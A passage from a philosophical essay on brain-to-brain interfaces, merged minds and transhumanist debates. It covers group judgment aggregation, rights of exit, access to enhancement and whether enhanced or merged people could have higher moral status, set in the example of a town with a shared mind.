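Experiments so far have linked brains but have not joined minds. In the 2019 BrainNet experiment, Jiang and colleagues had five groups, each with two senders and a receiver, play a game like Tetris. The groups made the correct move about 81 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The senders could see what the receiver had decided and send a correction before the block fell. When the experimenters made one sender's messages unreliable, receivers learned to give more weight to the other sender.

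This was a real achievement, but each message was only a yes or a no. The experiment also could not show whether linked people come to want the same things, because the experimenters gave all three the same goal before connecting them.

In an earlier experiment, brains worked together without any common purpose. In 2015, Ramakrishnan and colleagues linked the brains of three monkeys to a marker that moved in three dimensions. Each monkey could control only two dimensions, so none could reach the target alone. All three got a treat when the marker reached it. Each monkey was working only for its own treat, though together they looked like a team. Lyreskog and colleagues point out that the monkeys didn't know the others existed, so they can't have intended to cooperate.

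Philosophers usually say that people act together only if each intends the joint action and all of them know this. In Michael Bratman's version, their plans must also fit together. Linked brains may not meet these conditions. Lyreskog writes in *How Brain-to-Brain Interfaces Will Make Things Difficult for Us* that the participants needn't share goals, know each other's goals, or even know whether they are working with a person or a computer. A linked group can therefore perform very well while its members' values remain as far apart as before.

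The later advances that Zohny and Savulescu describe read activity from one brain but don't transmit it into another. In 2023 two research teams turned the brain signals of people with implants into sentences at 62 and 78 words a minute. Another team used brain scans and an AI language model to reconstruct the gist of stories that people were hearing or imagining. Such devices could form the sending half of a much better link between brains.

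Sotala and Valpola compare such links with the 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that connect the two halves of one brain. They estimate that merging two minds would take at least millions of connections. They cite a 2006 implant with 96 electrodes, and even a device with a hundred times as many would have fewer than 10,000. They suggest that the link might run through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain's outer layer, and that a brain would probably need months or years to learn to use one.

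Sotala and Valpola treat the gap as a matter of scaling up present methods. That may be true of information, but values are different, because Sotala and Valpola also think it might be possible to copy memories and skills from one mind to another without the desires that went with them. If so, people could one day know everything their opponents know and still oppose them.

### When majorities contradict each other

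A joined mind also needs a way to combine its members' judgments into one set. This is hard even when everyone wants the same thing. Suppose three members of the town's shared mind are considering whether to ask the council for more water. They agree that they should ask only if the warehouse will overheat without more water (p) and the farms can spare it (q).

| | p: the warehouse will overheat | q: the farms can spare the water | p and q: ask for water |
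|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | yes |
| Member B | yes | no | no |
| Member C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma. Danaher and Petersen cite List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* for its account of when a group counts as a rational agent. A rational agent can't hold all three of the majority's views at once.

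The shared mind could vote on p and on q and then draw the conclusion that follows. It would then ask for the water, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. If it instead voted only on whether to ask, it would decide not to, and to stay consistent it would have to deny p or q, although a majority accepts each. Every consistent set of answers overrides some majority. The members could avoid this by acting only on what all three accept, but here they agree on none of the three questions, so the mind would have no opinion and wouldn't ask for the water.

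In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. No rule can accept every combination of consistent individual views, give each member equal weight, treat every proposition in the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments. A group that wants consistency must give up at least one of the other conditions.

If three members decided about p and q by independent coin tosses, majorities would accept p and accept q but reject "p and q" in 6 cases out of 64, or about 9 per cent. In a very large group the figure approaches 25 per cent, because majorities would accept both p and q about a quarter of the time, while only about a quarter of the members would accept both claims themselves. People who reason together agree more often than coin tosses do, so the true rate would probably be lower.

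Whoever chooses the rule has power over the result. An engineer who knew the three members' opinions and wanted the water could have them vote on the two claims separately, while one who sided with the farmers could have them vote only on the request. Neither would need to lie or change anyone's mind. The members in this example share ultimate aims and disagree only about facts, so this kind of power would remain even if value conflict disappeared.

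Defenders of a narrow hivemind can reply that it would hold no votes, because a single mind would weigh the evidence once. That is a good answer for a mind that has already merged, but it does not explain how three sets of judgments became one. According to the theory of attention that Sotala and Valpola adopt, brain areas compete over what to represent, and whatever gets the most support from neighbouring areas wins. If linked brains worked the same way, the strength of their connections would act as a voting rule. The people who designed the connections would then have chosen that rule, perhaps without noticing it.

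### Power inside a joined mind

Lyreskog and colleagues classify linked minds by how directly a device acts on the brain and by how information flows between the participants. The flow may be unequal. In a network of a thousand people, a handful might receive everything while the rest send data and get back only a small part of it. Large networks would also need a computer, called an Organizer, to combine the members' contributions into a decision. As the network grew and the Organizer improved, the members would find it harder to tell why the network made a particular decision. Lyreskog and colleagues also suggest that an Organizer closely connected to many people might become an agent itself with those people's support, much as a patient with limited understanding can reach a competent decision with help from doctors and family.

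One member could also dominate another. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a woman whose partner uses mild electrical brain stimulation on her whenever she starts to doubt the relationship. The stimulation makes her feel slightly more attached to him, and she mistakes the change for her own mood. In a deeper merger, one mind might control everything the pair says and does, while the other is "locked out". Zohny and Savulescu add that a device could make abuse easier to prove than it is in ordinary relationships, where controlling behaviour often leaves no record. The law could require manufacturers to show users exactly how their link is being used, although a skilled abuser might hack the software.

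These safeguards work while there are still two people with separate interests to protect. They would be hard to apply to the town's shared mind, which presents itself as one person. The council would hear the same calm voice whether a member had dissolved into the shared mind, leaving nobody who could complain, or still existed but had been silenced by a few others.

Deep mergers would also make it harder to hold anyone to account. Suppose two people join their minds, commit a fraud, and separate. Lyreskog and colleagues ask whether both people are guilty, or whether the joint mind was, which no longer exists. They suggest the answer may depend on whether the merger can be undone. If it can't, courts might have to treat the whole as one large individual. If it can, courts could hold each member responsible for what she intended or could have foreseen. A member who couldn't have foreseen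 the outcome, because she never received the information, might then escape blame for a decision her brain helped to make.

### Conflicts that would outlast joining

Joining minds closely would probably end many quarrels that come from misunderstanding, much free-riding, and some of the members' favouritism towards themselves. It wouldn't make their values compatible. Sotala and Valpola describe two minds that join because both want to promote communism. After studying it together, the minds find that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist, or that one no longer believes communism works. They may then want to split up.

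Sotala and Valpola think longer and deeper integration might reduce the risk, though they note that single humans also have contradictory preferences. Danaher and Petersen argue that a hivemind might survive such tensions. Even so, the conflict would remain. Members of a hivemind could also often leave it, whereas a person who is torn can't leave herself. Zohny and Savulescu think that a member who wanted a "divorce" should usually get one, because nobody should have to share her experiences. The two minds would still have to divide their property and decide who was bound by the contracts they had signed as one.

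Conflict between joined minds could be sharper than conflict between people. Sotala and Valpola imagine a distant future in which several merged minds have traded or stolen so much from each other that they share nearly all their knowledge and memories, and differ only in their most basic preferences. It might then make more sense to talk about which preferences control which resources than about individual minds. Any quarrel between such minds over ultimate aims would be a conflict of values, since they would have little difference in knowledge to explain it. They would also have reason to distrust newcomers, since an enemy could build a mind with a hidden flaw and send it to join them.

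If joined minds stopped conflicting with one another, the people outside the group might have the most to fear. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers groups of uploaded minds whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. He argues that such groups could help solve global coordination problems, but that their internal discipline could also make them more likely to override human values. The loyalty that ends conflict inside a group can also make the group harder for others to resist, as it would with an army.

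A single mind that included everybody would have no rivals or outsiders. But Danaher and Petersen require consent, so one refusal would leave an outsider. Some people would surely refuse, as three thousand in the town already have, unless people's values had first grown alike, perhaps through years of relying on the same AI models.

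## The view that free choice and fair access can contain conflict

Some transhumanists don't expect people's values to converge. They imagine a future in which some people have changed themselves in many different ways and others haven't changed at all. On this view, they could live together peacefully if everyone were free to accept or refuse enhancement and everyone who wanted it could get it. They would still disagree about how to live, but each could live as they liked without having to persuade the others.

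### A right to change and a right to stay the same

The extropians, a group of mostly Californian transhumanists, gave an early version of this view. They took their name from "extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy. In *The Extropian Principles*, their leader, Max More (1998), uses the word for a system's intelligence, order and capacity to improve, among other things.

Max More rejects every plan for a perfect society. He wants instead an "extropia", an open framework in which individuals and voluntary groups set up whatever institutions they prefer. Some of these could be strict and hierarchical, as long as members have agreed to join and can leave. He would let people try arrangements that he thinks are foolish, but he excludes theocracies and authoritarian states because they can't allow dissent.

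His reason is partly practical. He argues that no group of experts can understand a whole economy, so a society learns more by trying many arrangements at once than by carrying out a single plan. This argument is persuasive when a dispute is about facts. If some residents of the town by the reservoir doubt that a shared mind can run a household, they can watch one try. But experiments can't settle a conflict of values, such as whether closeness is worth more than independence. In those cases, More's framework can at most let each side live by its own view.

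In *Morphological Freedom*, Anders Sandberg (2001) argues that people have a right to modify themselves as they wish, or to remain unmodified. He derives this right, morphological freedom, from more familiar ones. People have a right to live and to seek happiness, and because they have different ideas of happiness, they need the freedom to pursue their own. That freedom means little if somebody else controls their bodies. A person whose happiness requires a different body therefore has a right to change it. Since thought depends on the brain, freedom of thought also includes the freedom to alter one's brain.

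It is a negative right, so others must not interfere but don't have to help. A man may turn his skin green, for example, but nobody has to pay for it. The same right protects people who refuse to change their bodies. Sandberg imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing disabled people, some of whom have built their lives and self-image around a disability. Sandberg thinks a ban on forced treatment would not protect them enough, because the official could still denounce them as irresponsible and a waste of public money, so they also need a recognised right to have a different body.

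This gives people who want to change and people who don't a reason to support the same law. In the town, residents with and without implants could defend each other against a council that wanted everyone to be alike. But Sandberg restricts his argument to informed, consenting adults, and he sets aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a special case. Joining the shared mind, the town's deepest form of merger, might well change what a person wants, so morphological freedom covers it much less clearly than it covers a memory implant.

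### Access for everyone

A negative right to get an implant doesn't give anyone access to one. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) adds wide access as a basic condition of the transhumanist project, alongside global security and technological progress. Ideally, he writes, everybody should have the opportunity to become posthuman. His reasons include fairness and solidarity, but also self-interest, because wide access would win the project more support and improve each supporter's own chance of benefiting. It might also lead people to explore more of the possible ways to live.

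Bostrom wants people to be free to use the opportunity in different ways. People disagree about what would improve them, and some would rather stay as they are. A neighbour's disgust is normally no reason to interfere. He allows that freedom of choice "may need to be restricted" where one person's choice substantially affects others, but he doesn't say how large the effect must be.

He also argues that wide access is a reason to hurry. About 150,000 people die every day without the technologies that transhumanists hope for, so waiting until society can share enhancements fairly would mean more people die before getting any.

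### Libertarians and social democrats

Transhumanists who want both free choice and wide access disagree about what the state should do to secure them. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, James Hughes (2002) complained that the movement's libertarian majority had paid little attention to equality. He thought libertarians answered the fear of tyranny well by saying that individuals in a liberal society would choose for themselves, but had no answer to the fear that rich parents would buy healthier, cleverer and longer-lived children.

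Hughes wants national health insurance to cover enhancement, regulators to check that it is safe, and patent law to stop restricting access to it. He also proposes a guaranteed income, because he expects automation to destroy jobs. He thinks that differences in intelligence will never disappear, but that society could guarantee everyone enough intelligence to be an active citizen.

Hughes offers libertarians a selfish reason to agree. The first posthumans will be few, and many people will find them threatening. Weapons and superior reflexes won't save a badly outnumbered minority, so posthumans will need a strong democratic state to protect them. Hughes also accuses libertarian transhumanists of inconsistency, since they praise the market for evolving without a plan but want to replace their evolved bodies with planned ones. This charge is weaker than the first argument, because a person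 can plan her own body and still doubt that anyone can plan an economy.

In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes asks which technologies should be mandatory, which voluntary and which forbidden. A libertarian would want none to be mandatory. Ronald Bailey, reviewing the book in Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway*, objects that voters should have no more say over enhancement than over whom people have sex with. He notes that several of the social democracies Hughes admires had already banned some of these technologies, and that elected politicians in the United States once had tens of thousands of people sterilised.

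Sandberg gives a more general reason to distrust central decisions. An individual's mistake with her own body mostly harms her, but a government's mistake affects everyone it governs. This is a good argument for caution, though it applies equally to the company that updates six thousand implants in one night. Sandberg names large organisations along with governments as the worst abusers of biomedicine. Boing Boing's *Humanist transhumanism* (2005) describes a similar worry among left-wing critics, who fear that companies will tie people to subscriptions for patented organisms they can't live without.

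The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Hughes reports that More came to accept government precautions against catastrophes from technologies such as nanotechnology. Hughes also writes, in a passage that Reason quotes with approval, that early purchases by the rich will probably make enhancements cheaper and better for everyone. Both sides therefore expect prices to fall, but the social democrats want the state to shorten the wait for affordable enhancements.

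A democracy might not shorten the wait for enhancement for the people who wait longest. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) asks why the poorest 51 per cent of voters don't vote themselves the money of the richest 49. He answers that the middle 2 per cent can join either side. Whatever the poor offer them must come from the rich, and the poor want a share of it too. The rich can therefore offer the middle slightly more and still lose less than they would if the poor won. Nozick concludes that redistribution tends to benefit the middle class most. An enhancement budget might likewise pay for discounts on implants that the middle class could nearly afford. The poorest would gain more from a programme that the middle class also wanted to use, as they do from public schools.

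### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick argues that the largest state anyone can justify is a minimal one, which protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. In the last part of his book, he tries to show that such a state is also inspiring. He thinks people as different as Elizabeth Taylor and Bertrand Russell would not all be happiest in the same community. As Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, he therefore offers a "meta-utopia", a setting in which people can build many utopias and choose among them. This is the closest idea in political philosophy to More's extropia.

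Ralf Bader's *The framework for utopia* sets out the thought experiment behind this view. Suppose that anyone can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them. The inhabitants have the same power, so any of them who would prefer another world can imagine one and go there. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world that they would rather live in. So a stable world is a utopia by the standards of everyone in it. People who value different things, or value the same things to different degrees, will settle in different worlds.

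Real communities take the place of the imagined worlds. The state stops them from attacking each other and protects their members' right to leave. A community can be as strict as its members will accept. Even people who want to force their way of life on everybody may live by it among themselves, but the state won't let them impose it on others.

In the town, the framework works well for adults who mainly want to be left alone. The shared mind could live by its ideal of closeness and the unmerged farmers by theirs of independence, and neither group would have to refute the other. But the framework can satisfy only people's preferences about their own community. Bader points out that preferences about how other people live can't all be satisfied together, and many value conflicts involve such preferences. Some farmers believe that nobody should dissolve into a collective, so they would still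 object if the shared mind moved to the far side of the reservoir.

Children are a harder case because they don't choose the community they are born into. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* notes that Nozick's framework would permit some highly illiberal communities, while the state protects people's right to leave. The town council can't avoid deciding whether sixteen-year-olds may join the shared mind, because leaving the decision to each community would in effect let parents choose.

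Real communities, unlike imagined worlds, also affect one another. The warehouse and the farms draw on the same reservoir, so someone must decide who owns the water before either community can live as it likes. Nozick's state also doesn't secure fair access to enhancement. Jonathan Wolff, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, considers the minimal state closer to a nightmare than a dream for people who are old, sick or poor. A social democrat could keep the many communities and the right to leave them while giving the state more to do. As Bader says, many states larger than the minimal one also leave people room to experiment, even if only the minimal state allows every experiment.

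### Leaving when part of the mind stays behind

The right to leave does most of the work in this model, because it is what stops a community from treating its members badly. How well it works depends on the cost of leaving. Suppose that a woman values life in her community at V and life elsewhere at W, and that leaving would cost her C. She will stay as long as

V ≥ W − C.

If a member can easily move, her community has to treat her nearly as well as others would, but if moving is hard, she may stay somewhere much worse. Bader therefore warns that when people stay because moving is hard or because someone has coerced them, their staying doesn't show that their community is the best for them.

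People who leave an ordinary community may lose a house, a job and some friends. A merged person who leaves might also lose part of her mind. For example, a member of the shared mind might have learned hydraulic engineering after joining, with most of the skill running in the warehouse. She can leave whenever she likes, but her brain has never done the calculations alone, and she may not remember much of the past ten years.

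She could ask for a copy of what the warehouse holds. The copy would be useless without a machine to run it and a link to her brain, and she might have to pay for both. Many of the memories would also belong to other people. If she and two others solved a problem by thinking as one, her copy might contain their private thoughts, and deleting those might leave her with an answer she no longer understood. Or the shared mind could keep running her skills after she left, but then she would depend on her old community every time she worked.

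Residents with implants can leave more easily, at least if a second company can take over their devices. A resident who switched hers off might lose her perfect memory of the bylaws, but she would keep the mind she had before. If there is no second company, she can leave only by giving up the abilities she now uses to earn a living.

Merger also undermines Nozick's assumption that people's standards stay fixed while they compare communities. Bader explains that comparing communities by their members' own standards makes sense only under this assumption. Nozick also forbids imagining a world whose inhabitants prefer it by stipulation, since any world would then pass the test. A shared mind that adjusted each newcomer's desires would break this rule. The community would be stable, but its stability would be no evidence that it was good for anyone.

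A serious right of exit would therefore need substantial support. The town might require people to join in stages, make the shared mind keep usable copies of each member's memories, and pay for machines that can run those copies for people who leave. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas doubts that a minimal state could protect even ordinary exits. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, he argues that its taxes might stifle communities that produce little surplus, and that enforcing the right to leave would involve it in further decisions. Kukathas concludes that anarchy would suit Nozick's ideal better. But under anarchy, the engineer would have to negotiate for her memories with the community that holds them, so a libertarian who cares about her freedom to leave has some reason to accept a state more like the one Hughes wants.

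### Falling prices and the remaining lead

Critics of enhancement often predict a world divided into haves and have-nots. Sandberg replies that they assume new procedures will stay expensive, whereas the cost of technology generally falls exponentially compared with average wages. He adds that new products spread faster than they used to, both within rich countries and from rich countries to poor ones, seemingly in much less time than a human generation. He thinks inequality may come more from differences in what people value, and from regulations that keep prices high, than from the cost of the technology itself.

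Suppose that Sandberg is right and everyone eventually gets every product. The first buyers still have each one earlier. If capability doubles every T years, the leaders' capability after t years, measured from a starting level of 1, is 2^(t/T). A group that gets everything L years later has 2^((t−L)/T). Dividing the first by the second gives the size of the lead:

2^(L/T).

| Lag behind the leaders | Doubling every 5 years | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year |
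|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 2 years | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |

A five-year lag in access leaves the leaders twice as capable as those who follow if capability doubles every five years, and 32 times as capable if it doubles every year. The lead lasts as long as the doubling continues. Faster diffusion narrows it only if the lag shrinks proportionally faster than the doubling time, because halving both leaves the lead unchanged.

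This complicates Bostrom's case for hurrying. If capability starts at 1 and doubles every five years, then after ten years the leaders reach 4 and a group five years behind them reaches 2. If it doubles every year, the leaders reach 1,024 and the later group 32. Faster progress leaves the later group sixteen times better off, but it also makes the leaders' relative advantage sixteen times larger. Someone waiting for a cure should prefer fast progress, but someone who has to bargain with the leaders over water might prefer slow progress.

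The formula assumes steady doubling, so it doesn't show that such leads will occur. A computer that is 32 times faster doesn't make its user 32 times more persuasive. Some technologies also reach a ceiling. Once a vaccine gives complete protection, the first people to get it can't pull further ahead, and everyone else catches up. If the brain limits how much an implant can add, as Bostrom later argued, implants might reach a ceiling, though minds that ran entirely on computers might not.

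Leaders could also turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. Five years of better forecasts would be long enough for them to buy the best farmland around the reservoir, and they would still own it after implants became cheap. Hughes's public insurance would help most by shortening the wait for access. With capability doubling every year, cutting that wait from five years to one would shrink the lead from a factor of 32 to a factor of 2.

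### When everyone's advantage cancels out

Some advantages are worth something only while others lack them, so even instant access for everyone wouldn't help. Economists call such advantages positional goods. A memory implant improves a job candidate's chances if she is the only one who has it. If all the candidates get one, they have all had an operation to compete for the same number of jobs.

Few enhancements are purely positional. A nurse with a better memory makes fewer mistakes however good her colleagues' memories are. Bostrom (2003), in *Human genetic enhancements*, argues that the benefits of enhancement could be very large and that critics may exaggerate objections such as inequality. He may be right about better health, which is good for people even when everyone has it. But a memory implant that helps a nurse care for her patients can also be something she needs just to keep level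 with other applicants for her job, if they have implants too.

Positional advantages can also make a free choice feel compulsory. Suppose two residents apply for a job worth 10 to each of them. The price, risk and lost privacy of an implant together amount to a loss of 3. Candidates with equal abilities have equal chances, but a candidate with an implant always beats one without. The table shows the first resident's average result.

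| | Her rival declines | Her rival gets an implant |
|---|---|---|
| She declines | 5 | 0 |
| She gets an implant | 7 | 2 |

Each rival does better with the implant whatever the other does, so both get one and end up with 2, although both would have had 5 if neither had. Nobody has violated their morphological freedom. If the implant were also worth 4 to each of them apart from the job, both would end up with 6, and the competition would have pushed them towards something good. Much therefore depends on how far an enhancement helps people directly and how far it only helps them beat each other.

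Sandberg expects social pressure to be manageable. He argues that in a society that values diversity, some people will always refuse what the majority chooses, and the popularity of that choice may make refusing more attractive as a way to define oneself. That seems likely for tattoos or telephones, but an accountant who can't get work without an implant would find it harder to refuse one. Hughes warned of this kind of pressure in 2002, saying that businesses could require their employees to take vaccines against illegal drugs. A law against discrimination might stop an employer from asking about implants, but the employer could still hire whoever finished a test fastest.

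Bostrom's exception for choices that affect others could justify limits on enhancements that are mostly positional. But almost any enhancement that helps its owner compete affects her competitors, and if the exception covered all such enhancements, little freedom would remain. A libertarian could suggest that the town's accountants agree to stay unenhanced, as members of a sports league agree not to use certain drugs. That agreement would fail once an accountant in the next town offered to do the same work in half the time.

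Hughes's guaranteed income would also reduce the pressure, by making it less serious to lose the job, though it wouldn't change who wins it. In the example, getting an implant improves either resident's prospects by half the value of the job. If a guaranteed income reduced what the job added to her life from 10 to 5, she would gain 2.5 from the implant and lose 3, so she would be better off refusing it. An income wouldn't help in the same way when residents are competing over a political decision. Those who declined implants could live comfortably on it and still be outargued in the council whenever the reservoir ran low.

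## The view that merging would create a ranked society

Many critics of enhancement doubt that people who enhance themselves and people who don't will go on treating each other as equals, as the case for free choice assumes. They expect differences in ability to become differences in rank, with merged people at the top. Critics with opposing views of human nature share this concern. Some are conservatives who want to protect it, and others are left-wing scholars who distrust the whole idea of it.

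### Fukuyama and the basis of equal rights

When the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked a group of writers to name the world's most dangerous ideas, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism. In his entry, *Transhumanism* (2004), he warned that its first victim might be equality. He thinks people with unequal talents still have equal rights because they share a human essence, which matters far more than their differences in looks or intelligence. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he calls this essence "Factor X", meaning whatever remains of a person after everything accidental about her is set aside. He denies that it is any single ability, such as reason or language.

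His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. All humans share an essence.
2. They have equal rights because they share it.
3. Enhancement would change or remove this essence in some people.
4. Enhancement would therefore destroy the basis on which everyone claims equal rights.

Bostrom's reply, *Transhumanism: The World's Most Dangerous Idea?* (2004), focuses on the meaning of "essence". If the essence is something narrow, such as a normal human genome, step 2 looks arbitrary. Bostrom argues that an essence can support rights only if it is something much broader, such as the capacity for moral agency. But then step 3 fails, because a longer life or a better memory doesn't stop anyone from being a moral agent. He adds that liberal democracies promise equality under the law, which never required people to have equal abilities.

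This is a good answer to the argument as it stands, but part of Fukuyama's worry remains. Equality under the law lasts only while enough people believe in it. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* warns that egalitarian politics would be in trouble if scientists could reliably identify some people as more moral than others by their biology. Even a bogus science of this kind could help authoritarians justify their rule. In the town by the reservoir, the residents who want to restrict the vote on the water plan could make their case to the council with test scores alone, without a theory of human essence.

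### Bostrom's defence of posthuman dignity

Fukuyama belongs to a loose group of writers whom transhumanists call bioconservatives. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) distinguishes two of their fears. The first is that becoming posthuman would be degrading. The bioethicist Leon Kass, for example, expects complete technical mastery of human nature to leave people feeble and contented, like the characters in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom answers that these characters aren't posthuman, because their rulers deliberately stunted most of them, which is the opposite of what transhumanists propose.

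The other fear is violence between posthumans and ordinary humans. The legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predict that posthumans would see ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might attack first to prevent it. They want the law to treat inheritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity. Bostrom replies that laws and institutions already stop strong groups from enslaving weak ones. He notes that the tallest 90 per cent of people could gang up on the shortest tenth but don't. He also expects a continuum of people with different modifications rather than two separate species.

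That reply is more convincing for scattered individual enhancements than for merger. Tall people don't share a supplier, a private network or their thoughts. A group of linked minds could form a pact far more easily, and membership of a shared mind may be less a matter of degree than height is. Bostrom treats a being powerful enough to take over the planet as a separate case, and says its creator would have a duty to make sure it was humane.

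Bostrom then distinguishes dignity as moral status, especially a right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence of character, and argues that posthumans could have both. Fukuyama seems to fear that giving full moral status to new kinds of being would take it away from someone else. Bostrom points out that Western societies have extended full status to women, non-white people and men without property without anyone else having to lose it.

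The history is encouraging, but the people in it were asking for the same standing as everyone else, and posthumans might ask for more. A better comparison might be a town whose new residents all arrive richer, healthier and better educated than the old ones. Bostrom's examples are little help in predicting how those residents would behave.

Bostrom expects that posthumans might surpass the best people alive today in excellence. Rubin (2009), answering another of Bostrom's essays on dignity, draws on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who described dignity as a quality that inspires reverence. Some powerful people have very little dignity, and Rubin finds nothing in Kolnai to suggest that more power would bring more of it. Rubin thinks more power would more likely bring less dignity.

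Bostrom also argues that a hunter-gatherer might already consider modern people posthuman, since they read, drive and live much longer, yet modern people have kept their moral status. First Things' *Transhumanists and “Human Dignity”* calls this comparison inapt, because hunter-gatherers were fully human and not fundamentally different from us. The objection has some merit, since a hunter-gatherer's baby who grew up in a modern city would learn to read and drive like anyone else. That difference comes from people's surroundings, whereas a merged mind might itself be different. But this shows only that merging would be a bigger change than literacy, not that merged people would deserve more or less respect.

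### Habermas on people whom others design

In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worries instead that if parents choose their child's genes, the child may come to see herself as partly someone else's product. This could undermine what he calls the "essentially symmetrical relations between free and equal human beings". Parents also shape a child by bringing her up, but she can later argue with her upbringing and reject parts of it, which she can't do with her genome.

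Bostrom replies that a genetically modified person would have as much choice over her life as if chance had selected her genes, and perhaps more if the changes gave her better health and a wider range of talents. He compares Habermas's fear to false predictions in the 1970s that children conceived through in vitro fertilisation would suffer severe psychological harm.

Bostrom is probably right about how free the child would be, but Habermas is also concerned with her relationship with her designers. Unlike chance, her parents have intentions for her, and she can never design them in return. If her parents chose an implant instead, she might later remove it or change its settings, which she can't do with her genes. But whoever controls the implant can also keep sending it instructions, so they might never finish designing her.

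### Could merged people count for more?

The fear so far has been that people will wrongly treat merged humans as superior, but a stranger possibility is that people would be right to treat them that way.

A being's moral status is how much it counts morally in its own right. Most people think that a cat has some and a human has more. Allen Buchanan gave the best-known argument against any rank above the human one in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He draws on an idea that goes back to Kant, that a person is any being that can act on reasons and answer to others for what it does. He treats this ability as a threshold, so someone who reasons brilliantly is no more a person than someone who reasons adequately, just as a citizen of sixty has no more right to vote than a citizen of twenty. People already vary widely in how well they reason, and hardly anyone concludes that clever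 people have higher moral status. Buchanan says that better reasoning would give us an enhanced person, not a new and higher kind of being.

James Wilson had defended a similar view in *Transhumanism and Moral Equality* (2007), a reply to objections like Fukuyama's. He argues that anyone who now counts as a person will still count as one however far others enhance themselves, and that a being with much greater capacities would not be "more than an equal". The first claim is hard to deny, since a farmer doesn't lose her ability to reason when her neighbour gets an implant, but the second is disputed.

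McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, asks how inviolable people are. Most of us think it is wrong to kill an innocent person, but would accept it if nothing else could save a huge number of others. If so, people are almost, but not completely, inviolable, and a different kind of being could be more inviolable than we are. McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals, and who also live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being.

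Suppose that killing one innocent person is permissible only if there is no other way to save about 1,000 others from being murdered. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 900 or 950 supra-persons would be enough to justify killing an ordinary person. Killing a supra-person might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

Even so, McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that more of the same abilities wouldn't raise anyone's status. A new kind of ability might. Self-consciousness seems to have emerged as animal minds improved, and further improvements might produce something we lack. One of his examples is free will of the strongest sort, if humans turn out not to have it. Another is the ability to experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view, which is close to what a member of a broad hivemind might do. If McMahan is right,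 linking brains would be more likely to raise people's status than speeding them up.

In *Still unconvinced, but still tentative*, a reply to the philosopher David DeGrazia, Buchanan (2012) gives an answer that also applies to merging with machines. He argues that superior moral agents would be more admirable than we are, as a saint is more admirable than most of her neighbours, but would not have a higher moral status. If any increase in the capacity to answer for one's actions raises one's status, then ordinary people already have unequal status. If only a jump past some further threshold raises it, DeGrazia needs to explain where that threshold lies, which Buchanan thinks he hasn't done.

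McMahan concedes that his speculations prove nothing, but he finds it suspicious that the highest threshold should be just low enough to include every human and just high enough to exclude every animal. He writes that this picture seems "too congenial to be true".

### Agar's case against creating our superiors

In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Nicholas Agar (2012) thinks a higher moral status is probably possible even though nobody can describe it. He compares moral status to the classes in a language school. Small differences in a student's Spanish don't affect whether she is in the intermediate class, but a large improvement moves her up to the advanced one. Personhood could be a similar threshold. The differences between humans would then be too small to affect their moral status, but a much larger difference would affect it.

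Agar also explains why we can't say what the next class requires. If higher status depends on a form of reasoning, anyone who understood that reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would already qualify. He concludes that we should defer to minds better than ours, as he does in mathematics. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999… equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians tell him so.

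Agar thinks those better minds would probably recognise a moral status above ours, because we already recognise three levels (rocks, animals such as sheep, and persons) and practical reasoning has no obvious upper limit. This is weak evidence, since rocks have no moral status to speak of and the pattern therefore rests mainly on one step, from sheep to people. Deferring to enhanced minds could also lead to the opposite conclusion. If they sincerely reported that everyone who can answer for their actions counts equally, Agar would have reason to believe them.

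His argument against creating such beings assumes that they would never abuse their power. He worries about how they could justifiably treat ordinary people. Humans think it right to perform painful and fatal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for serious human diseases. If posthumans stood as far above us as we stand above monkeys, they might be entitled to experiment on us for the sake of their own health. The benefits would also be slow to reach us. Monkeys help researchers study Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would treat a sick monkey before a human patient.

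Agar calls posthumans of this kind "morally needy", because their needs would take precedence over ours. He argues that nobody is obliged to create them, because if they never exist, they have no unmet needs. He doesn't claim to be certain that higher status is possible, but he thinks that, as with climate change, a moderate chance of a very bad result is reason enough to hold back.

The argument about needs works best for new beings, but merger would usually start with someone who already exists. A woman who wants a better memory, or relief from depression, has needs now, and refusing her the technology leaves them unmet. Agar would answer that her gain can't make up for the harm to everyone who doesn't merge. That is plausible if merging would raise her moral status, but if it only might, refusing her is a heavy restriction. His argument is stronger if Susan Schneider's doubts that a person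 would survive merging are justified. If merging would kill the woman and create a new being in her place, stopping it would both prevent that being's creation and save her life.

### One boat and six people

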